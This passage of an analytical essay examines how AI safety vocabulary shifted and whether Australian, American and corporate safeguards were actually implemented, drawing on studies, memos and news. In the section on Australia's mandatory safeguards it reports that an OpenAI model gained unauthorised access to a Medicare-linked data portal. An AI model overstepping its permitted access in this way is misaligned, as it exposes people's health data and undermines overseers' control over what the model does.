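Safety benchmarks also cover only part of what "safety" suggests. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 81 per cent tested only for known kinds of risk, and just 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm.

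### Are vague words worth keeping?

Some practitioners would drop the word "guardrails". In June 2026, dxw's *Do we need to stop talking about ‘AI guardrails’?* presented both sides of a staff debate at the British digital agency. Opponents of the word argued that a motorway barrier is solid and fairly predictable, and that people can usually see where it broke. An AI guardrail may be only a firmly worded instruction to the model, or a second model that checks the first. Clients may then feel safe although nobody knows how likely the guardrail is to fail.

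The opponents also described AI guardrails as often non-deterministic, while McKinsey calls most of them fully deterministic. Both could be right if they mean different kinds of guardrails. A list of banned words gives the same result every time, but an instruction in a prompt may not.

The word's defenders at dxw replied that physical barriers fail too, since they corrode and people climb over them. They added that "guardrails" is already in the dictionary and commonly used for legal and constitutional limits, so a campaign against it would probably waste effort. Their defence shows that the word would be hard to replace, but not that using it does any good. Both sides agreed that clients need an honest account of the risks, whatever the controls are called.

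A better defence is that vague words help different groups cooperate. Feffer and colleagues, despite their criticism, accept that red teaming may be a valuable "big-tent idea". The interpretive viability that helps a consultant sell one project to three directors can also bring engineers, lawyers and customer-service staff to the same meeting. If the bank's engineers insisted from the start that a guardrail is a software filter, the lawyers might reasonably stay away, and the engineers would miss their knowledge of which kinds of bad advice lead to lawsuits.

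Organisations may also have to change an idea in order to use it. Ansari, Fiss and Zajac (2010), in *Made to Fit*, argue that few practices spread unchanged, because a practice may not suit an adopter's technology, culture or internal politics. They describe each adaptation by its fidelity, meaning how closely it resembles earlier versions, and its extensiveness, meaning how fully the organisation carries it out. This gives four patterns, which the invented bank can illustrate:

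- **Full and true:** the bank puts well-tested filters on all its chatbots.
- **Low-dosage:** it puts the same filters on one chatbot.
- **Tailored:** it finds that filters miss most bad advice, so it has trained staff check every answer about savings and calls this its guardrail.
- **Distant:** it publishes a page of rules on the intranet and does little else.

An engineer might say that the tailored version isn't a guardrail, but it could protect customers better than the filters would. Ansari and colleagues avoid assuming that the original version of a practice is the best. One of their examples is just-in-time production, which early adopters used to control the pace of work and cut stocks of parts, and which later adopters turned into a broad approach to eliminating waste and improving customer service.

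Ansari and colleagues even predict that when a practice fits adopters' technology badly, later adopters will change it more but also implement more of it, because they know more by then. If so, a word could lose its first meaning while the real work behind it grew. The article is theoretical and does not test this prediction. The study of American hospitals by Westphal and colleagues points the other way, since late adopters of total quality management tended to take the standard version. Ansari and colleagues also accept that a practice can be adapted so much that researchers should treat it as a different one, and the intranet page has probably reached that point.

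How much the vagueness matters depends on what people use the word for. Feffer and colleagues ask whether red teaming is concrete enough for regulation or "better suited to rallying than to rule-making". A loose word is enough to get the bank's departments to a first meeting, but the bank's contract with a filter vendor needs to specify what the filter screens, its two error rates on the bank's own messages, and whom to call when it stops working.

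## What have governments done with the words, and with the safeguards behind them?

Governments need exact words more than most users of the AI vocabulary do, because officials have to apply government rules and courts may have to interpret them. Unlike consultants, governments can also make a safeguard compulsory. Since 2024 the Australian and American governments have each issued a list of AI safeguards and then revised it. Comparing the versions can show whether the words or the safeguards lasted longer.

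### Australia's ten guardrails

In September 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) gave Australian organisations ten "guardrails". These are instructions, such as managing risks, testing systems and keeping records, rather than filters in the engineers' sense, so the government used the word in its broad business sense from the start. The department said it chose technical language to match international standards. It told businesses they could be sure that complying with the standard would also mean complying with international laws. A voluntary checklist cannot guarantee that, but the promise helps explain why a government would copy wording from abroad.

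At about the same time, the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Nine were identical to the voluntary ones, according to the law firm White & Case's *Australia launches new AI guidance*. The tenth voluntary guardrail was to engage with stakeholders, whereas the tenth mandatory one would have required a conformity assessment, in which organisations demonstrate and certify that they comply with the guardrails.

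In October 2025 the government replaced the voluntary standard with the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025). The new title drops the word "safety". The shorter version, Foundations, uses "guardrails" only once, in a note that the centre had "condensed 10 guardrails into 6 essential practices" and "removed redundant language". The table compares the ten headings from 2024, as White & Case lists them, with the Foundations text.

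| Guardrail, 2024 | Foundations guidance, 2025 |
|---|---|
| 1. Set up and publish an accountability process | A senior leader in charge and an AI policy, but no instruction to publish them |
| 2. Manage risks | Kept, with screening first and full risk assessments later |
| 3. Protect systems and manage data quality and origin | Shortened to extending existing data and cybersecurity practices to AI |
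| 4. Test and monitor | Kept, with advice to ask suppliers for proof of testing |
| 5. Enable human control | Kept, though low-stakes uses may need only automated monitoring |
| 6. Tell users about AI decisions and content | Kept |
| 7. Let affected people challenge outcomes | Kept |
| 8. Share information along the supply chain | Kept, as a later step |
| 9. Keep records so that third parties can assess compliance | Document everything so that the organisation can review itself |
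| 10. Engage stakeholders, with a focus on safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness | Kept, but without the words "diversity" and "inclusion" |

The new guidance keeps most of the list and makes parts of it easier to act on. White & Case calls the old standard broader and based on principles, and the new guidance more prescriptive. The Foundations text has 30 numbered actions, including 13 for organisations that are just starting. One of the later actions is to make a specific person accountable for every AI system.

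The most important loss is in the ninth guardrail. Records that third parties can use to assess compliance protect against symbolic adoption, because an outsider may notice that a review never took place. If the records are for the organisation's own use, they protect against it only if the organisation wants to find such lapses. The Foundations text does suggest that organisations consider independent testing of riskier systems, but as a later step.

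Human oversight became looser as well. The guidance calls for "meaningful human oversight" but allows automated monitoring to count when little is at stake. This may be a sensible use of scarce staff, but it doesn't put a human in the loop. The guidance also lists oversight as a first step and training for the overseers as a later one. A small business could therefore appoint an untrained overseer and believe it had made a proper start, although the result might be close to the "token human-in-the-loop" that Amer and colleagues warn about.

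Some of the lost detail may matter little in practice, because the centre also published a longer version for specialists and a guide matching provisions in the old and new documents. The department confirmed that the longer version built on the old standard, so an organisation that had written its policies around the ten guardrails could keep those policies.

The government called its advice "guardrails" for 13 months, then kept most of it under another name. The National AI Centre's executive director, Lee Hickin, presented the shorter list as "streamlined" after work with industry. This looks like the renaming that fashion theory predicts, except that the government wasn't selling a replacement and the text changed in substance as well as in name. Both documents are voluntary, so they are evidence of what officials recommended, not of what businesses did.

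### What became of the mandatory version?

When the law firm White & Case wrote about the new guidance in late 2025, it considered the fate of the mandatory guardrails unclear. The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, had argued that they would discourage innovation. On 2 December the government settled the matter for the time being by publishing a National AI Plan. *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, by the law firm MinterEllison, reports that the government would not impose the proposed guardrails or pass a standalone AI act. IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* quotes the plan as saying that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks.

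No company had to carry out a conformity assessment, but observers disagreed about whether the proposal was dead or only paused. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, wrote both that the government had "dumped" the guardrails and that it was pausing work on them. Three legal scholars, Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), called the decision "a major reversal" in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*. They added that a new A$30 million AI Safety Institute would help the government manage specific harms.

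The government had a reasonable case for relying on existing law. If the invented bank operated in Australia and its chatbot misled a customer about her savings, consumer law could already apply. But she would have to notice the mistake and complain after losing money. If officials had classed the chatbot as high-risk, the mandatory guardrails would have required the bank to show that its safeguards met the rules, whether or not anyone complained.

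An incident revived the question of mandatory rules within a year. In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's universal healthcare system. The government commissioned a review in September, after OpenAI reported the breach. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that on 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced mandatory safeguards for frontier developers. Developers would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and report incidents quickly to the government. A new regulator would enforce the rules. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) links the decision to wider unease over a string of hacking incidents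 involving AI companies.

These obligations differ from the mandatory guardrails proposed in 2024, which would have covered organisations that use AI in high-risk settings and might have included the bank. The 2026 rules are for the companies that build the most capable models, so a bank that rents a model would have no new duties. However, the new rules come closer to what engineers mean by alignment. The review recommends that the government consider making companies report misaligned behaviour.

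The obligations are also not yet law. Despite its title, *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) reports that the government expects to legislate in early 2027 and has not yet specified the civil penalties. In Australia, the softer advice outlasted the word "guardrails", and both outlasted the plans for compulsion. The government returned to compulsion, for different companies, after one of those companies' models broke into a government website.

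### An American safeguard with a new name

The American list comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees federal agencies' spending and management. In March 2024, under President Biden, OMB issued memo M-24-10, which covered AI that was "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting". Agencies had until December 2024 to adopt minimum practices for these systems or stop using them, unless they got an extension or a waiver. Each agency also had to appoint a chief AI officer and publish a compliance plan, and the largest had to set up a governance board.

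The Trump administration rescinded that memo in April 2025 and replaced it with M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memo, very different in tone, requires agencies to cut bureaucratic bottlenecks and "redefine AI governance as an enabler of effective and safe innovation", which is an unusually open instruction to change what a term means. It also promises swift action "with sufficient guardrails in place" but doesn't define "guardrail".

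M-25-21 merged the two old categories into one, "high-impact" AI. A use of AI is high-impact when the system's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. If a benefits office wanted a model to recommend which disability claims to refuse, and expected its staff to follow most of the recommendations, it would have to test the model under realistic conditions before launch. It would also have to write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, the quality of the data and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and have someone independent review the use before an official accepted the risk.

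After launch, the office would have to watch for harmful effects, train the people who work with the model and build in a fail-safe to limit damage. It would also have to give claimants a consistent way to appeal and users a way to give feedback. Having an employee oversee the model would not automatically exempt the office, because a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

An agency can avoid these requirements in several ways. They don't apply to a pilot of limited scale and duration that the chief AI officer has approved. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. Or the agency can conclude that the system's output is not a principal basis for any decision of the relevant kind. If none of these exceptions applies and the system doesn't meet the requirements,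 the agency must stop using it.

Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, said the new memo had "in large part" kept the earlier practices, and took this as a sign that support for them was not partisan, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The memo dropped some practices, including a specific duty to find and reduce algorithmic discrimination and the option, in some cases, to have a human make a decision instead of AI. It also gave agencies a new deadline of 3 April 2026, 16 months after the original one. Even so, the written safeguards lasted longer than the names of the categories, and survived a change of president even though the new president had revoked the executive order behind the first memo.

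### Agencies that published plans

*Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, a Stanford study by Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), examines whether agencies complied. Only five of 40 agencies (12 per cent) had published the AI plans required under a 2019 executive order. By October 2024, 30 of the 35 largest agencies (86 per cent) had published either a plan under M-24-10 or a written statement that they did not use AI.

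The two groups differ, and large agencies have more staff to write plans. Across all 266 agencies in the study, only 55, about a fifth, had published a plan or a statement. But all 24 of the main departments and agencies had done so, 19 of them by the deadline, so the improvement was real. OMB had also made failure easier to see by giving agencies a template and asking them to post their lists of AI systems at a standard web address.

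These figures count documents. Wang and colleagues also read the 42 compliance plans and recorded what each contained:

- 37 plans (88 per cent) referred to an internal body for governing AI.
- 25 (60 per cent) reported that the agency was developing guidance on generative AI.
- 14 (33 per cent) specified that it was establishing safeguards and oversight for generative AI.
- 9 (21 per cent) gave details of how it was putting those safeguards into effect.

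More agencies report having a committee than explain how a safeguard works. An agency may have done more than it wrote down, and a plan partly describes what the agency intends to do. Still, the pattern fits Meyer and Rowan's theory, since a committee is easy to create and easy for outsiders to recognise.

The study's evidence on staffing and funding supports the same conclusion. Of the 80 chief AI officers whom agencies had publicly named, 89 per cent already held another senior post, such as chief information officer. Such a person knows the agency's systems and has some authority over them, but has less time for AI. About two-thirds of agencies did not specifically request AI funding in their budget proposals for 2025. Excluding the Defense Department, those that did requested an average of $270,000 to support their chief AI officers. That might pay for one or two specialists, but hardly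 for testing and monitoring dozens of systems.

### After the deadline

FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, contacted 28 agencies after the April 2026 deadline. It compared their answers with the public inventories where agencies list their uses of AI.

Some agencies had completed their entries. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in nine fields on safeguards for each of its 90 high-impact systems in use, including tools that help staff review colonoscopies and breast examinations. Labor reported that it had put all the practices in place and had paused or dropped anything that fell short, but its only high-impact system was a tool that removes personal details from documents. Completed entries take effort and give investigators something to check, but an entry saying that a test took place is weaker evidence than the test results.

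The inventory fields let readers check what an agency claims about its safeguards. A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but according to NASA's own inventory, staff were still developing the monitoring and nobody had finished an independent review.

Other agencies withdrew systems. Veterans Affairs moved four from "deployed" to an earlier stage or retired them, the State Department retired one that had been in a pilot phase, and NASA removed uses that did not meet the requirements. This is the best evidence that the memo changed what agencies did, because an agency loses something when it gives up a working tool. But the rules no longer apply to a system that has been moved back to "pre-deployment", and nobody can confirm from an inventory that employees have stopped using it.

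Two agencies instead changed how they classified their systems. The Environmental Protection Agency relabelled a records-management system as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did the same with two uses of AI at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, which freed them from the requirements. These decisions may be right. An office assistant that drafts emails is not normally a principal basis for decisions about anybody's rights, and an agency that wrongly labelled it high-impact should correct the mistake. But the timing is awkward, and the public can't tell from the new label alone whether the agency reconsidered the risk or only changed the paperwork.

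A change like this has the same effect as a looser definition of "guardrail". The safeguards remain just as strict on paper but apply to fewer systems. The change would be particularly hard to spot in a compliance rate, since an agency can reach 100 per cent either by improving its systems or by reducing the number that the safeguards cover.

Energy also reported one of the few waivers. Its chief AI officer had waived the independent review of a search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though the department had not classed the tool as high-impact and so presumably did not need the waiver. Anex-Ries expects waivers to become more common and thinks they will be a good indicator of how the work is going. An agency that waives a requirement at least admits publicly that it is not meeting it.

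At that point, the departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had neither updated their inventories nor answered FedScoop's questions. They may have had the safeguards, but Homeland Security had some of the most sensitive systems, including Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph a person and look for a match in a biometric database. The department had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept that as an excuse because agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

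Compliance was very uneven, and it tended to be easiest to confirm where the stakes were lowest. Labor could report full compliance for a tool that removes personal details, while the public had no current account of the safeguards on an app that identifies people in the street. In every case where officials stopped using a system, they had a deadline and an explicit duty to stop. Australian businesses had no such deadline or duty under the voluntary guardrails.

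### A human in the loop needs a human

Officials sometimes give up a safeguard openly because they can't staff it. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable". Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that cutbacks had left the department without the staff or contractors to do it. Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work and report back to people afterwards.

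Rojas did propose safeguards. The agents would have minimal privileges, and they would run without a person overseeing them only where the agency had a good risk-management framework, had analysed its networks and could keep the agents within a protected zone. Software would monitor the networks continuously. For routine work, these technical limits may well protect people better than a tired employee who approves everything. Under the Australian guidance, such monitoring might even count as "meaningful human oversight" of a low-stakes task.

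A log of what the agent did would not be enough for the benefits office in the earlier example. A claimant who has lost her disability payments needs someone with the authority to reconsider the decision. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop and compared careless use of AI to giving a gun to a child.

Rojas is one official, and the remark is not department policy. But Meyer and Rowan would have expected an organisation to keep the reassuring phrase after the reviewers had gone. Here, review became impractical first, and an official then rejected the phrase. The safeguard suffers, but an agency that openly admits it has no reviewers invites a discussion of what should replace them, whereas one that keeps a nominal reviewer may never have it.

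### From "safety" to "security" and "standards"

Governments have also renamed the bodies that test AI models. Britain created its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the new name as a break with regulation and censorship.

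Both bodies kept up their core practice of testing advanced models for dangerous abilities after their names lost the word "safety". The American centre also kept the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and assessing risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. A reader who saw only the new names might wrongly think that the Americans had given up safety testing. The British change was more than cosmetic, because the government used the narrower word "security" to mark some subjects as outside the institute's focus.

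Australia still chose the word "safety" when it announced its AI Safety Institute in late 2025, months after the British and Americans had dropped the word and shortly after Australia's own guidance to business had done the same. Political preferences within each government seem to explain these choices better than any general rise or fall of the term.

### "Super Intelligence" by order

The most thorough change of vocabulary came on 29 September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order as one to replace the term, and *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the White House presented it alongside an accord with AI companies.

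The name went from a speech to official policy in about a week. Trump proposed it at the United Nations, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), "super" won 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes, and the order cites no other consultation.

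The order did not change any legal definition. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. In the order, SI means what a federal statute already defines as artificial intelligence, which is roughly a machine-based system that pursues goals set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until late November, to propose a new statutory definition, which only Congress could enact.

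AI researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. Under the order, "Super Intelligence" also includes the Labor Department's tool for removing personal details. The meaning of "guardrail" widened gradually, but the order extended "superintelligence" to ordinary office software in a day.

The wider meaning could cause confusion. The same week that Newsweek reported on the order's effects, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. He meant very powerful future systems, but under the executive branch's usage, his proposal would also cover software that sorts medical records. An official who wanted to warn colleagues about superintelligence in the older sense would now need a different word.

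In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey describes a more routine problem for organisations that deal with the government. An agency's guidance may refer to SI while a supplier's contract, its internal policies and state laws still refer to AI. The terms cover the same systems in some settings but not necessarily in all, so somebody has to check each time. Researchers will have a similar difficulty, because mentions of "AI" in federal documents may fall steeply after September 2026 for reasons unrelated to how much AI the agencies use or how carefully they use it.

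Not everyone adopted the new term. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government called it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or near the level the term describes. Trump called people who still used the old name "the enemy".

Federal officials have mostly complied, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 6 December 2026). The State Department has an acting director of "super intelligence workforce enablement", and its new diplomats take an "SI module". But both the State and Energy Departments still use "AI". A State Department website calls an AI supply chain initiative its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance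 "Super Intelligence for science", and six of the 12 projects it listed from its Office of Science have "AI" in their names.

A presidential order can therefore change job titles and headlines within weeks, while the working vocabulary changes more slowly. The September order barely affects the safeguards. M-25-21 predates it, so its text did not change, and an agency with a high-impact system must still test it, monitor it and hear appeals, whatever the agency calls the technology. An agency that had not done those things by April could comply fully with the September order without starting them.

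## Do companies that adopt the words change what they do?

Unlike American federal agencies, companies rarely have to publish inventories of their AI systems and safeguards. So researchers have searched corporate websites, surveyed managers and interviewed the staff responsible to find out whether companies act on their words. In New York City, they could also study a law that makes some employers publish test results. Most of this evidence concerns companies that buy AI or build it into ordinary products, rather than frontier developers.

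### Principles as a way to recruit scientists

*Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices* (Ahmed and Jia, 2024) reports the largest search for firms' published AI principles. Ahmed and Jia listed 8,734 firms that held an American AI patent or had advertised at least five AI jobs in 2019. Between November 2022 and May 2023, six research assistants looked for each firm's principles, accepting only English texts on its official website or blog. They found principles at 125 firms, or 1.4 per cent.

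That is surprisingly few for a supposed fashion. Many of the firms were start-ups that did little or no AI research, but even among the 1,828 firms in Ahmed and Jia's statistical dataset, the share was below 5 per cent. The number was rising and has probably risen a good deal since, because the search ended only six months after ChatGPT appeared.

The texts were very alike, and their main themes were privacy, transparency, fairness and bias. DiMaggio and Powell's theory predicts this kind of similarity, but companies might have listed the same problems because they are the obvious ones.

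Ahmed and Jia think that companies publish principles partly to attract AI scientists. These scientists are scarce and many care about responsible AI, so a company that needs them has to offer more than money. To test this, Ahmed and Jia counted each firm's advertisements for AI jobs that required a doctorate, and controlled for its size, revenue, research spending and industry. Each one-unit rise in their logarithmic measure of hiring was associated with 22 per cent higher odds of having principles, equivalent to a chance of about 6 per cent rather than 5 per cent. The number of AI patents a firm held made no clear difference, which suggests that researchers have an influence that other AI developers lack.

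A firm that hires many AI researchers may also know more about the harm AI can do. Ahmed and Jia reply that when their analysis included both a firm's research output and its demand for specialists in deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, only demand still predicted adoption. But firms that publish more research also tend to hire more researchers, and the main analysis had only 496 observations, so it can't separate the two effects very reliably.

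If companies adopt the vocabulary to recruit staff, the adoption could be either symbolic or substantive. A job applicant sees only the website, but a scientist who joins the company can see whether it keeps its promises, and can protest or leave. In October 2018, Google withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon contract, citing a conflict with the AI principles it had recently published. Its employees had protested an earlier military contract. But staff have this power only while they are hard to replace, and Ahmed and Jia note that many firms cut their AI ethics teams during layoffs.

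The source of the pressure seems to matter among large global firms too. Social pressure is associated more with designing responsible AI policies than with carrying them out, while competitive pressure is associated more with carrying them out. This may be because a business customer can ask for a demonstration, whereas the public usually sees only the policy. Only a small share of these firms has put responsible AI into practice on a large scale.

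### Surveys of policy and practice

A website search can't show what happens inside a company, so surveys ask managers directly. *Sceptical by design* (Blasco-Arcas and Lee, 2026), a discussion paper from ESCP Business School, reports that 75 per cent of organisations have policies on the use of AI but fewer than half monitor their systems for accuracy or misuse. It credits the 75 per cent to Stanford's AI Index for 2026 and gives no separate source for the monitoring figure.

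If both figures came from the same organisations, more than 25 per cent of them would have a policy but no monitoring, even if every organisation that monitored its systems also had a policy. If the figures came from different surveys, the difference between them would show very little.

Some of the gap may also be harmless. A usage policy tells employees what they may do with AI tools, and might forbid them to paste customers' details into a chatbot. Monitoring for accuracy matters more to an organisation that runs its own system. An accountancy firm whose staff use AI only to draft emails could write and follow a sensible policy and still have no system to monitor.

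Both figures probably depend on self-report, which tends to overstate what companies do. A manager may want the company to look good, or may assume that another department is checking the system. The bias is likely to be larger for monitoring than for policies, because a policy document either exists or doesn't, while "monitoring" could mean a daily automated test or an occasional glance at complaints. The real gap may therefore be wider than the reported one. Managers can also understate monitoring if they don't know about checks that their engineers run.

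Employees' reports of their own misconduct are less likely to make a company look better than it is. Blasco-Arcas and Lee cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy KPMG in which half of American workers said they used AI tools at work without knowing whether they were allowed to, and 44 per cent said they knowingly used AI improperly. Some of these breaches may have been trivial, and KPMG advises companies on such risks. But a policy that employees haven't heard of, or choose to ignore, has little effect on daily work.

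Blasco-Arcas and Lee also use a PwC study to argue that good governance benefits companies. In that study, the companies that gained most from AI were 1.7 times as likely as others to have a responsible AI framework. But successful companies can more easily afford frameworks, and PwC helps clients build them. The comparison doesn't show that the framework caused the success, or that anyone followed it.

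A manager can also sincerely give a confident but mistaken answer. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed a director at a large technology company, whom they call Siva. He said he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team and that ethical problems "rarely surface" because the company was well managed. Siva might well have reported effective oversight on a questionnaire, even though academics had criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

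### Ethics staff without authority

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current and former responsible AI staff at technology companies and consultancies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and other events. Few interviewees described open hostility. Engineers and product managers usually said they were happy to help, but ethics staff often lacked the authority or the money to change a product.

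Launch dates were a common obstacle to ethics work. Product managers controlled time and budgets, and senior managers expected frequent launches. Teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when a serious change would delay the launch. One former engineer said no vice-president wanted to help the ethics team get in the way of a launch.

Performance targets made ethics work harder, because companies judged product teams by numbers such as revenue and monthly users, and fairness had no agreed number. When ethics staff offered tools for comparing a model's accuracy across demographic groups, engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often nobody could tell them. One intern had to look for proof that a harmful feature would cost the company more than fixing it would, and never saw anyone find such proof. The intern had three bosses in three months because the company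 kept reorganising its teams. Ethics staff relied on personal relationships to get anything done, so each reorganisation could undo months of work.

As a result, individual employees carried much of the risk. Dave, as Ali and colleagues call him, had started the AI ethics work at his company. He left because he expected to discover a serious problem just before a launch and have no protection if he reported it. Several interviewees said the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work.

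Ethics staff did sometimes succeed, in some cases without the approved vocabulary. One interviewee, Kate, said she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams because the words were loaded. Instead, she offered to help them make a better product. A researcher who counted mentions of responsible AI in her meetings would have missed this work.

A small minority of interviewees described a formal process in which each product went through an impact assessment early in development, and a committee had to approve any product classed as a sensitive use. With this process, a review doesn't depend on an employee like Dave being brave or well connected.

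Ali and colleagues consider AI ethics a likely case of means-ends decoupling because its results are hard to measure. Some of their findings fit, such as staff spending time looking for a fairness metric when they could have been fixing products. But much of what they found is policy-practice decoupling, as when a company promises fair AI and then launches a product nobody has checked for fairness.

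The interviews are better evidence of how this happens than of how often. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many refused, often because of confidentiality agreements. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms to ask about responsible AI. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a team for it at their company. Six acquaintances aren't a representative sample, but a team that product managers have never heard of can't be reviewing many of their products.

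### When everyone means well

Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) argue in *Beyond the principle-practice gap* that it is too simple to say a company either follows a principle or doesn't. They interviewed 14 people involved in AI systems for fighting human trafficking, some in law enforcement and others in business, research or support for survivors. All were committed to ending exploitation, but they had very different ideas of what responsible conduct required. Given their shared commitment, empty talk is an unlikely explanation for these differences.

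For example, two interviewees could both truthfully say that their organisations take privacy seriously, though their practices differed greatly. One interviewee's organisation had built a chatbot for people who might be victims. Its designers assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot has no accounts, doesn't collect internet addresses, resets after two hours without activity and has a button for leaving quickly. The other interviewee, who gathered intelligence from the dark web, thought that finding victims justified exploiting almost any personal data. For this person, privacy mainly meant protecting the data already collected.

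Do-Ngoc and Carmel describe four points at which an ethical concern can weaken or disappear, which the invented bank can illustrate:

1. **Perception:** the chatbot team treats wrong advice about savings as an ordinary error rate and never sees it as an ethical problem.
2. **Judgement:** the team sees the problem but decides that the launch date matters more.
3. **Action:** the team wants to fix the problem but has no budget, or believes that the software supplier is responsible.
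4. **Materialisation:** the team builds a good check, but nobody maintains it after the people who built it leave.

Each point has its own remedy. Ethics training might help a team that hasn't noticed the problem, but not one that lacks the money to fix it. One interviewee, who was developing a tool to detect forced labour at sea, knew the project needed long contact with the people the tool would affect. The fellowship supporting the work provided neither the funds nor the connections for this, and the prototype remained unfinished. A critic who accused this person of ethics washing would have overlooked that lack of support.

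Good practice can also be invisible. The developers of a tool for screening workers for signs of exploitation considered collecting photographs to tell apart people with similar names. Frontline staff supported the idea, but the team decided the risk of harm was too great. An auditor who saw no photographs in the finished tool wouldn't know that the team had considered them and why it had rejected them. Do-Ngoc and Carmel therefore recommend that developers record the options they reject and their reasons.

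Do-Ngoc and Carmel's account is better at explaining gaps between words and practice than at showing that they don't exist. If the bank's employee approves refunds without reading them, there is a gap whatever caused it. The argument is stronger for words like "privacy" and "fairness", whose meaning people have to work out in each case. The study also rests on limited evidence, because the researchers relied on what people told them and didn't watch anyone at work. Commercial companies may have more reason than anti-trafficking organisations to say things they don't mean.

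### A law that required disclosure

In July 2023 New York City began to enforce Local Law 144, which covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Mayuga (2025), the head of the city department that enforces it, told the city council that employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. Researchers could therefore compare a public record with a legal duty.

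The audit compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and racial groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. By a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

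For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students act as job seekers in the autumn of 2023 and search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The students and researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, 14 (about 5 per cent) had posted an audit.

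Wright and colleagues explain why nobody outside the companies can know whether the other 95 per cent were breaking the law. An employer needs an audit only if its tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. A tool meets that test under the city's rules only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one be covered, because the other gives slightly more weight to the interview. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. Some may use no such software, or may notify candidates by email, which the students couldn't see. Others may have carried out an audit and illegally kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that a missing report doesn't show whether an employer obeyed the law or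 broke it.

Twenty-six employers answered the researchers' questions, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, to comply with the law. This employer had changed its practice because of the law, but its website would have looked the same as that of an employer ignoring the law.

Employers also had a reason to hide bad results. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.8 might help the plaintiff. In a companion study, several auditors reported that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Employers withholding bad results would explain why there were so few, though some of the tools may have been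 fair. The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses.

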